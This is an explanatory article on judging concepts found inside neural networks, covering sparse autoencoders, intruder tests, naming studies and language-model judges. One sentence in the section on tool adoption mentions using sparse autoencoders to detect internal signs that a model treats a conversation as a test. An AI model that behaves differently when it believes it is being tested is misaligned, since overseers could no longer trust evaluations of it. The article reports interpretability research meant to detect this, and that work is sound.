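# How to judge concepts discovered inside neural networks: coherence, importance, completeness, stability and usefulness

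## What a discovered concept is, and what can be asked of it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights, which a training procedure has adjusted until the outputs are usually right. Nobody can tell just from reading the weights why the network labels one photograph "wolf" and the next one "dog". Concept discovery methods look for an explanation by running a trained network on many inputs and searching its internal computations for recurring patterns. Researchers call each candidate pattern a concept. One concept might be active on patches of snow or, in a language model, on legal terms. Researchers don't specify these concepts in advance, which makes the approach attractive but also makes it hard to tell a good concept from a bad one.

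### Activations, and a model cut in two

A network computes in layers. The first layer turns the input (the pixels of an image, or text cut into word-pieces called tokens) into a list of numbers. The second layer turns that list into another, and so on up to the output. The list that a layer produces for one input is called the input's activation at that layer. In Pythia-70M, a small language model often used in this research, the activation at each token is a list of 512 numbers.

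A researcher can cut the network at any layer. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) writes the model as f(x) = g(h(x)). The first part, h, computes the activation a = h(x), and the second part, g, turns the activation into a prediction. For an image classifier, the prediction is a list of raw scores called logits, one for each class, and the class with the highest logit is the model's answer. For a language model, there is one logit for each possible next token. Cutting the network lets a researcher alter a, run g on the altered version, and see how the prediction changes.

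An activation with p numbers is a point in a p-dimensional space, and there is a fair amount of evidence that directions in that space often correspond to things people can name. A concept vector is such a direction, written as a list of p numbers. A concept score measures how strongly the concept is present in one input.

In the older method for finding a concept vector, a person first chooses the concept. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes the procedure. The person collects examples that have the concept, such as striped things, and examples that lack it, then trains a simple classifier to separate their activations with a flat boundary. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to that boundary. This works well if the person already knows which concept to ask about. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani,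 Zou and colleagues, 2019) argues that there are endless concepts to ask about and that people may well pick the wrong ones. Its method uses an algorithm to propose the concepts, without labels for them.

### Three ways of finding concepts

Most discovery methods fit one formula. Run n inputs through h and stack the activations as the rows of a table A, with n rows and p columns. Then look for two other tables such that

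A ≈ UVᵀ.

The k columns of V are the concept vectors, and U, which has n rows and k columns, holds the scores. (Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped so that the multiplication works.) Each activation is a row of A, and it roughly equals the sum of the concept vectors, each multiplied by its score. If the concept vectors are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), and an input has scores 2 and 3, the rebuilt activation is (2, 3, 7). Fel, Boutin and colleagues showed that the main methods all minimise the squared difference between A and UVᵀ but put different restrictions on U and V. Mathematicians call this dictionary learning, so papers often call the whole concept set a dictionary.

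Clustering has the tightest restriction, because each row of U has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Ghorbani and colleagues took 50 images of a class and divided each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture textures, object parts and whole objects. They resized every segment, ran it through the image classifier Inception-V3, and grouped the resulting activations with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres and updates the centres until they stop moving. They then discarded segments that lay far from their centre. The centre of each cluster is the concept vector. Each segment belongs to exactly one concept, so a patch that shows a fence in the snow must be assigned to either fence or snow.

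Matrix factorisation lets an activation be a mixture of concepts. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the concept vectors to be at right angles and achieves the smallest reconstruction error possible for a given k. But it looks for directions in which the activations vary, so it can miss a dog's head if every picture contains one. Its scores can also be negative, and a score of minus two for snow is hard to interpret. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) forbids negative numbers in U and V, so concepts can only be added together. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) applies NMF to random crops of all the images that the model assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, because the aim is to explain the model, mistakes included. For a new image, it holds V fixed and solves for the non-negative scores that best reconstruct the image's activation.

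A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first one from a few active units out of a large set. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), an encoder turns the activations a into scores c = ReLU(Ma + b), where M and b are learned weights and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A decoder then computes the reconstruction â = Mᵀc. Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + α‖c‖₁. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the scores times a constant α, and it pushes most scores to zero. Each unit is called a latent and counts as one discovered concept. Its row in M is the concept vector, and its entry in c is the score. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the decomposition is an ordinary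 linear matrix factorisation, so it fits A ≈ UVᵀ like the other methods, apart from a constant term. Unusually, k is normally larger than p. This choice is based on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, and that this works because only a few features are present at a time. Bricken and colleagues therefore split a layer of 512 neurons into between 512 and 131,072 latents.

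These tools are now widely used. Google's interpretability team released sparse autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 language models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool for studying safety-relevant behaviour, such as internal signs that a model is treating a conversation as a test. The same notes report that many latents are "boring" because they concern syntax or particular tokens, and that even a short transcript yields thousands to millions of latent activations, which are too many to check by eye.

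### Why there is no answer key

One can test an image classifier by counting its errors on photographs that people have labelled, but concept discovery has no such labels to check against. Bricken and colleagues looked for a metric that could serve the same purpose and found none satisfactory. Instead, they inspected latents by hand, checked how often each one fired, measured reconstruction error, and tried the method on artificial models where they knew the right answer.

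Reconstruction error is a poor guide to the quality of discovered concepts, even though the discovery methods minimise it. Fel, Boutin and colleagues measured the relative error for ten classes of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and got 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. They recommended NMF although PCA had the lowest error, partly because people find NMF's concepts easier to interpret. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also notes that no objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate two features that always occur together. If wolves and snow always appear together in the data, for example, one vector for wolf-plus-snow rebuilds the activations as well as two separate vectors would.

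With artificial data, researchers know the true concepts in advance and can check whether a method finds them. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated a million activations, each 768 numbers long, from concept vectors they had chosen, and trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on them. They then compared each learned vector with its true counterpart by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. With 3,072 true vectors, all equally common, the standard sparse autoencoder averaged 0.983, but with 12,288 it averaged 0.367. The method can therefore work nearly perfectly or fail badly depending on the data, and Choi and colleagues say it is unclear which of their settings is closest to a real model.

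There are several reasons to doubt the concepts found in real models. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data with the same settings can return substantially different dictionaries when only the random seed changes, which led Choi and colleagues to ask whether the concepts belong to the model or to the autoencoder's training procedure. Bricken and colleagues worried that, because an autoencoder learns from activations alone, its latents could reflect patterns in the data that play no part in what the network does. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) stress in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* that there is no guarantee that latents match anything a person would recognise.

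Human labels provide a partial check on discovered concepts. Klotz and colleagues compare latents with attributes that people have marked in photographs, such as a bird's striped belly. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a rediscovery test, which checks whether the latents of an autoencoder trained without labels match object classes that people had already labelled. Success on known concepts is some reason to trust the method on unknown ones, but a limited one, because the unknown ones may be harder to find. These tests also give no credit for finding a concept that the model relies on but no annotator thought of.

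### The requirements

Ghorbani and colleagues thought a precise definition of "concept" was hard to give, and listed properties that a good one should have instead. They named meaningfulness, coherency and importance, and said that the list was a starting point. Later work added completeness, stability and utility. In short:

- A concept is meaningful if an example of it means something on its own and different people give it similar meanings.
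- A concept is coherent if its examples look alike to people and differ from the examples of other concepts, so that a judge can pick out an example that does not belong.
- A concept is important to the extent that the model's output depends on it.
- A concept set is complete to the extent that one can recover the model's predictions from the concept scores alone.
- A concept set is stable if the same concepts return when someone repeats the search with another random seed or other data.
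- An explanation has utility to the extent that people do better at some task with it than without it.

Completeness, stability and usefulness were added later, and each covers something the earlier criteria miss. Yeh and colleagues argue for completeness because a method might return several concepts that are all mildly related to the prediction but miss the one that matters most, and scoring concepts one at a time would never reveal the omission. Fel, Boutin and colleagues measure stability by extracting concepts from different subsets of the images, pairing them up and comparing their directions. They warn that a method that gives different concepts each time undermines confidence in all of them. The *CRAFT* experiments measure usefulness by having people study some images with the model's predictions and the explanations, then predict the model's output on images they have not seen. An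 explanation can look excellent without helping people make those predictions.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, advises against assuming that a concept will do well on every requirement because it does well on one. It separates recovering the true structure, describing a latent correctly, identifying what the model actually computes, and being useful for a task, and it holds that each claim needs its own evidence. For instance, a latent can be useful for steering a model's behaviour even if the accepted explanation of its role in the model is false.

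### A toy classifier

A very small example makes it easier to see how the requirements come apart. Imagine a classifier that decides whether a photograph shows a wolf. Its first part, h, detects three things and outputs a 1 or a 0 for each: snow, pointed ears, and a fence. Each is present in half of the photographs, independently of the others. Its second part, g, computes

wolf logit = 3·snow + 1·ears + 0·fence − 2,

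and the answer is "wolf" when the logit is positive. The fence has no influence, so four cases cover everything:

| Snow | Ears | Wolf logit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | −2 | not wolf |
| no | yes | −1 | not wolf |
| yes | no | 1 | wolf |
| yes | yes | 2 | wolf |

This is a bad wolf detector, since it outputs "wolf" exactly when there is snow. Real classifiers can behave similarly. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the most important concept for the class "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball, and 48 of the 50 training images they checked contained a jersey.

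Now suppose that a discovery method has returned all three concepts without error. The fence concept may be perfectly coherent, with examples that anyone would recognise as fences, but it still has no effect on the output. Ghorbani and colleagues give the real example of asphalt, a texture present in almost every photograph of a police van. They therefore expect it to form a tidy cluster, but it turns out to be unimportant for recognising the van, whereas the lettering "Police" is important.

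Conversely, an incoherent concept can matter a great deal to the output. Suppose a poorer method returns one concept vector pointing halfway between snow and fence. Its examples mix snowy fields with garden fences, and a person would see two kinds of thing in them. Yet subtracting the part of each activation that lies along this vector changes the answer from "wolf" to "not wolf" in three of the four snowy combinations of ears and fence.

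Whether pointed ears are important depends on which output one measures. Ears always raise the logit by 1. Under the logistic function, this raises the probability of "wolf" from 0.73 to 0.88 when there is snow and from 0.12 to 0.27 when there is none, but it never changes the answer. Ghorbani and colleagues define an important concept as one whose presence is necessary for the correct prediction. Ears do not meet that definition, because every photograph gets the same answer without them. However, their method ranks concepts by a score that depends on whether a small push along the concept vector raises the class score, and by that measure ears count in every photograph.

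## Coherence: can people spot the example that does not belong?

The intruder test checks whether a concept is coherent. A judge sees several examples of the concept and one example from elsewhere, and has to pick the one from elsewhere. This is easy if the concept is coherent, but the judge has to guess if it is a jumble. The task has a right answer, whereas asking people whether the examples belong together only collects opinions, and people who expect a theme can usually find one.

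### The origin of the test

The test comes from research on topic models, programs that find themes in a collection of unlabelled documents. A topic model gives every word a probability within each topic, and researchers usually present a topic as a list of its most probable words. As with discovered concepts, there is no list of correct topics to check against. Researchers had mostly judged topic models by how well they predicted the words of unseen documents, and assumed that the topics were meaningful. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) proposed testing the topics themselves with a task called word intrusion.

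Each question combined a topic's five most probable words with an intruder. The intruder was improbable in that topic, so that it would not happen to fit, but probable in another, so that it would not stand out just for being rare. Judges saw the six words in random order and picked the one that did not belong. For example, most people pick "apple" from dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, but see no obvious intruder in car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire. A topic's score is the fraction of judges who pick the intruder. Eight paid online workers answered each question. Wrong answers could also be informative. For one topic, which contained political words plus "taxis", 87.5% of the judges picked "taxis" instead of the intruder, although the model had placed "taxis" in the topic.

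Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model on articles from the *New York Times* and Wikipedia. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, was generally the best at predicting unseen text, but its topics did worst in the tests with human judges. As with reconstruction error, a good fit to the data did not guarantee a result that people could understand. However, Chang and colleagues noted that their comparison might be flawed, because when a model finds closely related topics, the intruder may come from a topic similar to the one being tested. This makes the intruder harder to spot even if the tested topic is coherent. Tests of discovered concepts have the same problem.

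### Results for images and text

Ghorbani and colleagues adapted the test to images. Thirty people answered 34 questions, in which they had to pick the one image out of six that was "conceptually different from the rest". Four questions were for practice, fifteen used concepts that ACE, their clustering method, had found in an image classifier, and fifteen used concepts that people had labelled by hand. Participants averaged 14.9 out of 15 (99%) on the discovered concepts and 14.6 (97%) on the hand-labelled ones. Both scores are so close to the maximum that the test could hardly have revealed a difference. ACE also removes outlying segments, which probably raised its score.

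The scores in the CRAFT study were much lower. Fel and colleagues showed people five crops from images of one class, four from one concept and the fifth from another concept of the same class. The 36 machine-learning experts found the intruder 70.19% of the time, and the 37 laypeople found it 61.08% of the time.

Fel and colleagues thought that some concepts were too broad. A classifier gradually merges the things it detects in a class, so a concept found in a late layer may combine things that are still separate in an earlier one. To split a concept, they took the 10% of crops with the highest scores for it and factorised those crops' activations at an earlier layer. Accuracy on the resulting sub-concepts was 74.81% for experts and 67.03% for laypeople. The gain was statistically significant for laypeople (p = 0.043) but not for experts (p = 0.18). The researchers also showed participants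 a crop that belonged to both a concept and its sub-concept, and asked which of the two groups it fitted better. Experts and laypeople both chose the sub-concept about three times in four. That result is statistically much stronger, but perhaps less surprising, because a narrow group that contains the crop is likely to look more like it than a broad one.

In *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, Graziani, O' Mahony and colleagues (2023) looked for the directions along which a classifier's activations vary most and ranked them by their effect on the output. They then used clustering to split the directions that seemed to mix several things. Thirty participants each answered ten questions, picking the image fragment that did not belong from a set of five, four for one concept and one for another. Each fragment showed only the pixels where its concept was most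 active. Average accuracy was 88%.

For text, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, tested ECO-Concept, a classifier that learns 20 concepts during its own training, with a language model's feedback on how comprehensible they are. It therefore doesn't explain an existing network. Participants saw four highlighted passages and picked the odd one out. Participants' accuracy with ECO-Concept ranged from 70% on scientific citations to 90% on film reviews and news articles. Three competing methods scored between 35% and 85%. ECO-Concept came first on all seven datasets, but sometimes narrowly. Each figure seems to rest on 60 answers (20 concepts per method, three answers per concept), so its lead of 86.7% to 85.0% on Twitter posts would be a difference of one answer.

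### Correcting for lucky guesses

These percentages come from tests with four, five or six options, so they include different amounts of luck. Suppose a judge really sees the intruder in a share s of the questions and guesses blindly in the rest. If c is the chance that a blind guess is right, then

accuracy = s + (1 − s)c,

and solving for s gives

s = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c).

With six options, c is 1/6. The corrected score is 0 for someone who always guesses and 1 for someone who never misses.

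| Test | Options | Accuracy | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues, discovered concepts | 6 | 99% | 0.99 |
| Ghorbani and colleagues, hand-labelled concepts | 6 | 97% | 0.96 |
| Graziani and colleagues | 5 | 88% | 0.85 |
| Fel and colleagues, experts, concepts | 5 | 70.19% | 0.63 |
| Fel and colleagues, experts, sub-concepts | 5 | 74.81% | 0.69 |
| Fel and colleagues, laypeople, concepts | 5 | 61.08% | 0.51 |
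| Fel and colleagues, laypeople, sub-concepts | 5 | 67.03% | 0.59 |
| Sun and colleagues, best datasets | 4 | 90% | 0.87 |
| Sun and colleagues, worst dataset | 4 | 70% | 0.60 |

After this correction, CRAFT's laypeople saw the intruder in only about half of the questions. The correction is rough because few guesses are completely blind. A judge who can rule out two of the five crops guesses right one time in three, so the formula overestimates how often the judge saw the intruder. More importantly, the formula corrects only for luck, so the table is not a reliable ranking of methods.

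### What makes the question easy or hard

How hard an intruder is to spot probably depends most on where it comes from. Suppose the concept is grey fur in photographs of wolves. Anyone can spot a container ship's hull as the intruder, but many people will miss a wolf's ear, which is also grey and furry. CRAFT's intruders always came from the same class, which makes the test hard. Graziani and colleagues only required the intruder to come from a different concept vector.

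The design of the test can make a large difference to the score. In a later experiment, described in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues showed 41 participants an image with one highlighted region and asked which of five concepts from the same class it belonged to. Like the intruder test, this assignment task is easy only if the concepts are coherent. Participants chose correctly 42.93% of the time for ACE, compared with 99% in the intruder test. They reached 70.24% for the new method, HU-MCD, which cuts images into objects with a dedicated segmentation model before clustering them.

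With chance at 20%, the corrected scores are 0.29 for ACE and 0.63 for HU-MCD. Even these are shaky, because participants could choose up to three candidates, and someone who picks three of five at random will include the right one 60% of the time. The researchers also excluded anyone who scored below 20%, which raises the averages. The drop can't all be attributed to the same-class candidates, since the classifier and classes also differed from those in the original ACE study. Still, a fall from 99% to 43% is too large to treat either number as a fixed property of ACE's concepts.

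*When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026) compared six topic models on 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals, with philosophy students as judges. The more similar an intruder was to the topic's words, the less often the judges found it. The correlation was −0.145, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0079) but accounts for only about 2% of the variation. Adjusting for similarity lowered the leading model's score by 1.35 percentage points and left the order of the models unchanged. This is somewhat reassuring for comparisons within one study, but it is little help in comparing studies, because these intruders all followed one selection rule and the gap between a ship's hull and a wolf's ear is probably much wider than the gaps among them.

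The number of options affects more than the odds of a lucky guess, because it also determines how many genuine examples the judge can learn from. Suppose the concept is snow and the judge sees four photographs: one of a snowy field, two of a dog in snow, and one of a dog on grass. The intruder is the dog on grass, but a sensible judge might notice that three of the photographs show dogs and pick the field. Accidental patterns like this are less likely with six options, because five of them are genuine examples of snow. Using six options therefore makes the concept clearer as well as making lucky guesses rarer, but the formula corrects only for lucky guesses.

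The choice of genuine examples also matters. Chang and colleagues used each topic's five most probable words, and Grobrügge and colleagues represented each concept by its ten most typical segments. This is a reasonable way to test whether a concept has a clear core, but judges never see the many other inputs where the concept may be present more weakly.

### Concepts that the test can misjudge

The twenty highest-scoring passages for a latent in a language model might all come from contracts, while passages with middling scores come from contracts, recipes and software manuals. If the test uses only the top examples, the latent passes easily, but anyone who concludes that it stands for contracts will be wrong about much of the text on which it is active. The remedy is to draw examples from several ranges of the concept score and report the accuracy for each, because accuracy on the top examples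 alone can't distinguish this latent from one that is coherent across the whole range of scores.

Mixed concepts can also do surprisingly well. One vector that Graziani and colleagues found for the class "police van" responded to tyres and police graphics, but also to dogs' chests. They separated the two with their clustering step. Would an intruder test have exposed the mixture? Suppose half of the examples show van parts and half show dog fur, the intruder resembles neither, and each question uses four examples drawn at random:

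- In 2 cases out of 16, all four examples are of the same kind, and the intruder is obvious.
- In 6 cases out of 16, there are two of each kind. The intruder is the only item without a partner, so a careful judge finds it.
- In 8 cases out of 16, there are three of one kind and one of the other. Two items now look out of place, and the judge is right half the time.

Accuracy is therefore 12/16, or 75%. A concept with two unrelated meanings gets a corrected score of 0.69, as good as the best CRAFT result, so a decent score in an intruder test is weak evidence that a concept has a single meaning. Checking which wrong answers the judges choose would help, because here those answers would mostly be genuine examples of the rarer meaning in each question.

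Two concepts may also look alike. Grobrügge and colleagues also tested an earlier method, multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD), which lets a concept occupy a subspace of several directions instead of a single one. Participants called 50.34% of its concepts recognisable, not significantly more than ACE's 45.66%. But they assigned only 31.22% of its regions correctly, fewer than for ACE. Grobrügge and colleagues attribute this to MCD's concepts within a class looking very similar, so that people could recognise each one alone but couldn't tell them apart. Such a concept should pass an intruder test when the intruder comes from another class and fail when it comes from the same class. Both results would be correct, since coherence requires that a concept's examples be alike and that they differ from other concepts' examples.

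Prouteau and colleagues tested the two halves separately for topics. They added a task called topic word mixing, in which judges see eight words and decide whether they come from one topic or two. In the two-topic questions, the words come from a topic and the one most similar to it. Of the six models, Top2Vec scored lowest in the intruder test, with 69.3%, but highest in the mixing task, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.80. Its topics were apparently rather loose but easy to tell apart. However, the mixing results are noisier, because judges agreed less often. Their agreement was 0.27, compared with 0.69 for intruders, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

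The intruder test can fail when a concept is real but people don't recognize it. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) describes two such topics found in the *New York Times*. One, from property listings, included the words bedroom, bath, taxes, market, listed and broker. The other, from obituaries, combined condolences and mourning with "board of directors". Only 23% of the judges found the intruder in each topic, which comes to 0.08 after correcting for guessing among six options. People who didn't have the newspaper in mind couldn't see what connected the words.

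Something similar could well happen with image classifiers. Grobrügge and colleagues list a mismatch between how the model measures similarity and how people judge it as one possible cause of concepts that look incoherent. A low score can therefore mean that the concept is a jumble or that the judges are missing something, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Discarding every concept that fails would leave mostly concepts that people could have thought of themselves, which defeats much of the purpose of discovery.

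Better-informed judges partly solve the problem. Chang and colleagues removed proper nouns from their texts because judges in early trials needed too much encyclopaedic knowledge. Hoyle and colleagues asked judges whether they knew the words. Judges said they did about 70% of the time for one neural topic model, D-VAE, and over 90% of the time for the two other models. D-VAE's scores rose substantially when the researchers dropped answers from people who didn't know the words. But better-informed judges wouldn't have helped with the property listings, whose words everybody knows.

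### Human ratings and their automatic stand-ins

Human tests are slow and expensive, so topic-model researchers looked for a formula that would give the same verdicts. The most common one is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how much more often two words occur near each other than they would by chance:

NPMI(x, y) = log[P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))] / (−log P(x, y)).

Here P(x) is the share of short stretches of text that contain word x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both words. If each word appears in 1% of the stretches and both appear in 0.5%, the NPMI is 0.74. NPMI is 0 for unrelated words and 1 for words that always occur together. A topic's score combines the values for all pairs of its top words. A related measure, C_V, compares the top words' wider patterns of co-occurrence.

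The early evidence was encouraging. In *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014) had people rate the topics from Chang and colleagues' data on a three-point scale. Averaged over whole topic models, the ratings correlated with the intruder scores at 0.90 for Wikipedia and 0.915 for news. Lau and colleagues also trained a program to find intruders from word counts. Its average scores mostly correlated with the human averages at above 0.9 when the counts came from the same kind of text as the topics. Each of these correlations rests on only nine models, though. For single topics, the program's scores correlated with the human scores at only about 0.6, while the scores of two groups of human judges correlated at about 0.75. On this evidence, the program works better for comparing whole sets of topics than for judging whether one topic is coherent, which is what someone deciding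 whether to trust a single concept needs to know.

Researchers adopted automatic measures of coherence and largely stopped using human judges. Hoyle and colleagues reviewed forty papers that introduced neural topic models and found that none had evaluated coherence systematically with human judges. They then compared automatic and human scores themselves, using at least 15 judges per topic because they had calculated that the eight in the 2009 study were too few. On NPMI, D-VAE clearly beat a classical model and another neural one. The human results were much closer, with D-VAE doing better on the intruder test and the classical model doing better on ratings. Across individual topics, no automatic measure had a correlation above 0.48 with either kind of human score. At best, about one in five of the differences that were significant on an automatic measure had no counterpart in the human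 scores. For the intruder test alone, the figure was about three in ten.

Part of the explanation is that NPMI tends to be higher for obscure topics, since rare technical terms often occur together and seldom anywhere else. The conflict was even starker in the 2026 comparison by Prouteau and colleagues, which used specialised academic text. Top2Vec had the highest C_V of the six models, between 0.72 and 0.80 depending on the number of topics, but the lowest accuracy in the intruder test. BERTopic had the second-lowest C_V, between 0.52 and 0.62, but the highest accuracy, 90%. The human scores were very uncertain, with five judges per question.

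Researchers already use these measures to evaluate discovered concepts. Sun and colleagues use C_V to assess whether the words that most strongly activate a concept belong together. On hotel reviews, a competing method, Cockatiel, scored slightly higher on C_V than their method, ECO-Concept (0.49 to 0.48), but participants found 66.7% of Cockatiel's intruders, compared with 76.7% of ECO-Concept's. Images have no word counts, so the natural substitute would be the distance between examples in a network's activation space. ACE forms its clusters by keeping those distances small, so it would score well on a measure that used the same network, whether or not people could see what the examples in a cluster had in common.

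## Meaning: can a concept be named, and can a machine do the judging?

People can often tell that a concept's examples belong together without agreeing on what to call them. Agreement on a name is easy to measure, but it is much harder to check whether the name correctly describes what the network responds to.

### Naming image concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether people agree on names for ACE's concepts. In each of 15 questions, 30 participants saw two groups of four image segments, along with the images they came from. One group showed a single concept and the other contained random segments from the same class. Participants chose the more meaningful group and described it in one word. They chose the real concept 95.6% of the time, a score of 0.91 after correcting for guessing. But on average only about 56% of them used the most common word or a synonym, and the two most common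 words covered 77% of the answers. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

Ghorbani and colleagues concluded that the concepts have consistent meanings across people, which seems a little generous. A photograph of someone's back will contain the concept if the network responds to people but not if it responds to faces, so anyone who picks the wrong word will make wrong predictions about the network. However, the one-word limit probably makes agreement look worse than it is, because two people who would both have said "a person's face" might shorten it differently.

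The naming test also can't show whether the majority is right. To address this, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, made images for which they knew the correct concepts. Each of 15 shapes appeared in an image with probability one half, and only five of the shapes determined the image's labels. They then took five concepts from each of several discovery methods. For each concept, people saw the ten examples closest to the concept vector and named the shape the examples had in common. Twenty people each judged two methods, and each method had eight judges.

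| Method | Relevant shapes found (of 5) | Concepts on which people agreed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| ACE, using square patches | 3.0 | 4.625 |
| ACE, using image segments | 2.75 | 4.75 |
| PCA | 3.875 | 4.375 |
| k-means | 3.75 | 4.75 |
| Yeh and colleagues' method | 5.0 | 5.0 |

With the patch version of ACE, people agreed on 4.6 of the five concepts, but only 3.0 were correct. All eight judges got exactly three, so a few careless participants can't explain the errors. The judges may have described the pictures accurately, since ACE's examples could have shared a shape unrelated to the labels. As with the fence in the toy wolf classifier, a theme can be obvious to everyone without affecting the output.

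The perfect result for Yeh and colleagues' own method warrants some caution. The method searches for concepts that let it recover the right labels, which gives it an advantage in a test that counts label-relevant shapes. Real photographs also don't divide neatly into 15 shapes.

### Handing the job to language models

Thirty people can name 15 concepts in an afternoon, but a sparse autoencoder may have a hundred thousand latents for a single layer. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe individual neurons of GPT-2 and then tested its descriptions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, turned this idea into an open-source pipeline for latents:

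1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent is active.
2. Show a language model 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the latent is active, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a short description.
3. Give the description to a second language model, the judge, and ask it to predict where the latent is active in other passages. The automated interpretability score measures how good the predictions are.

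Describing a million latents would cost an estimated $200. One latent was active on phrases such as "will return to" and "circle back", and the pipeline described it as covering words for directional movement or change, often a return or reversal.

There are several ways to score a description. In simulation, the judge predicts how active the latent is at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. In detection, the judge only says whether the latent is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the judge says whether the latent is active on those tokens. A description that names the right word but the wrong context can do well at fuzzing and noticeably worse at detection, so both are worth running.

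*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, uses a version of detection. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), which applies the benchmark, a language model writes a description of the latent from 15 passages of 21 tokens, and the judge then classifies 14 other passages. Two of these contain the latent's highest activations, two come from a random draw that favours stronger activations, and ten are random text. The score is the fraction of the 14 that the judge classifies correctly.

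A score of 0.7 on this scale is no better than having no description. A given latent is rarely active in random text, so a judge that ignores the description and always answers "inactive" will usually get 10 out of 14, or 0.71. A judge that recognises the two strongest passages but misses the two weaker ones gets 12 out of 14, or 0.86. A score above 0.9 allows at most one mistake.

The description also depends on which examples the language model sees. Paulo and colleagues found that the examples that activate a concept most strongly tend to produce descriptions that are specific but too narrow, while examples from the whole range of activations can produce descriptions too vague to mean much. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that these choices account for most of the variance in scores.

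Some latents have a clear meaning that this procedure can't easily find. Paulo and colleagues describe one that makes the model produce words related to reputation. Its meaning is obvious from its effect on the output, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern, and its detection score is only 0.6.

### Testing latents without descriptions

A low automated score can mean that a latent is incoherent or that the language model described it badly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid this problem by dropping the description and going back to the intruder test. Each question has four passages that activate the latent and one intruder that activates other latents but not this one. Randomly chosen tokens are marked in the intruder, about as many as are marked in the real examples, so that the marks don't give it away.

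The researchers draw the four real examples from the same tenth of the latent's activation range, and they repeat the test for different tenths. This identifies latents that, like the earlier "contracts" example, are coherent only at the top of their range.

Paulo and Belrose did the human judging themselves, on 56 latents from a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65% of the time, or 0.56 after correcting for guessing among five options. When the examples came from the top of the range, they found it 78% of the time. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven.

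Claude Sonnet 3.5 was given the same test, and its scores for the 56 latents had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. The two human judges agreed with each other only slightly better, with a correlation of 0.87 on a smaller set of latents. That figure is rough because it rests on three to five questions per latent. The choice of model also matters, since Llama 3.1 8B found only 27% of the intruders, hardly more than chance.

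Machine scores seem to agree less with human judgments when they rely on descriptions. On the same 56 latents, human intruder scores had a correlation of 0.84 with Claude's intruder scores, 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.50 with detection scores. The intruder test is the better choice for predicting whether people will find a latent coherent, but it doesn't produce the name that most people who use latents want.

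*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps judging concepts separate from naming them in its study of a protein structure model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 takes the intruder test without seeing any description, and a separate call to Sonnet 4.6 writes a one-sentence description as a hypothesis. Few people could check the judge's answers, since the examples are stretches of protein sequence. The good agreement between people and machines on English text may not carry over to protein sequences.

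Paulo and Belrose also tried a variant in which all five passages activate the latent, but one activates it at a different strength from the rest. If a latent stood for a simple yes-or-no property, nobody should be able to find the odd one out. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak example among four of the strongest 51% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. So for many latents, a name that fits the strongest examples fits the weak ones less well.

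### Descriptions that are too broad

Suppose a latent is active on "Tom", but only after "Hello". A language model that sees the examples may well describe it as "the name Tom". *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this example to explain why automated descriptions tend to cover all the cases where a latent is active and many where it isn't. The paper checked this informally by turning descriptions into search patterns and comparing the matches with the latents' real activity. About half of the descriptions were practically perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

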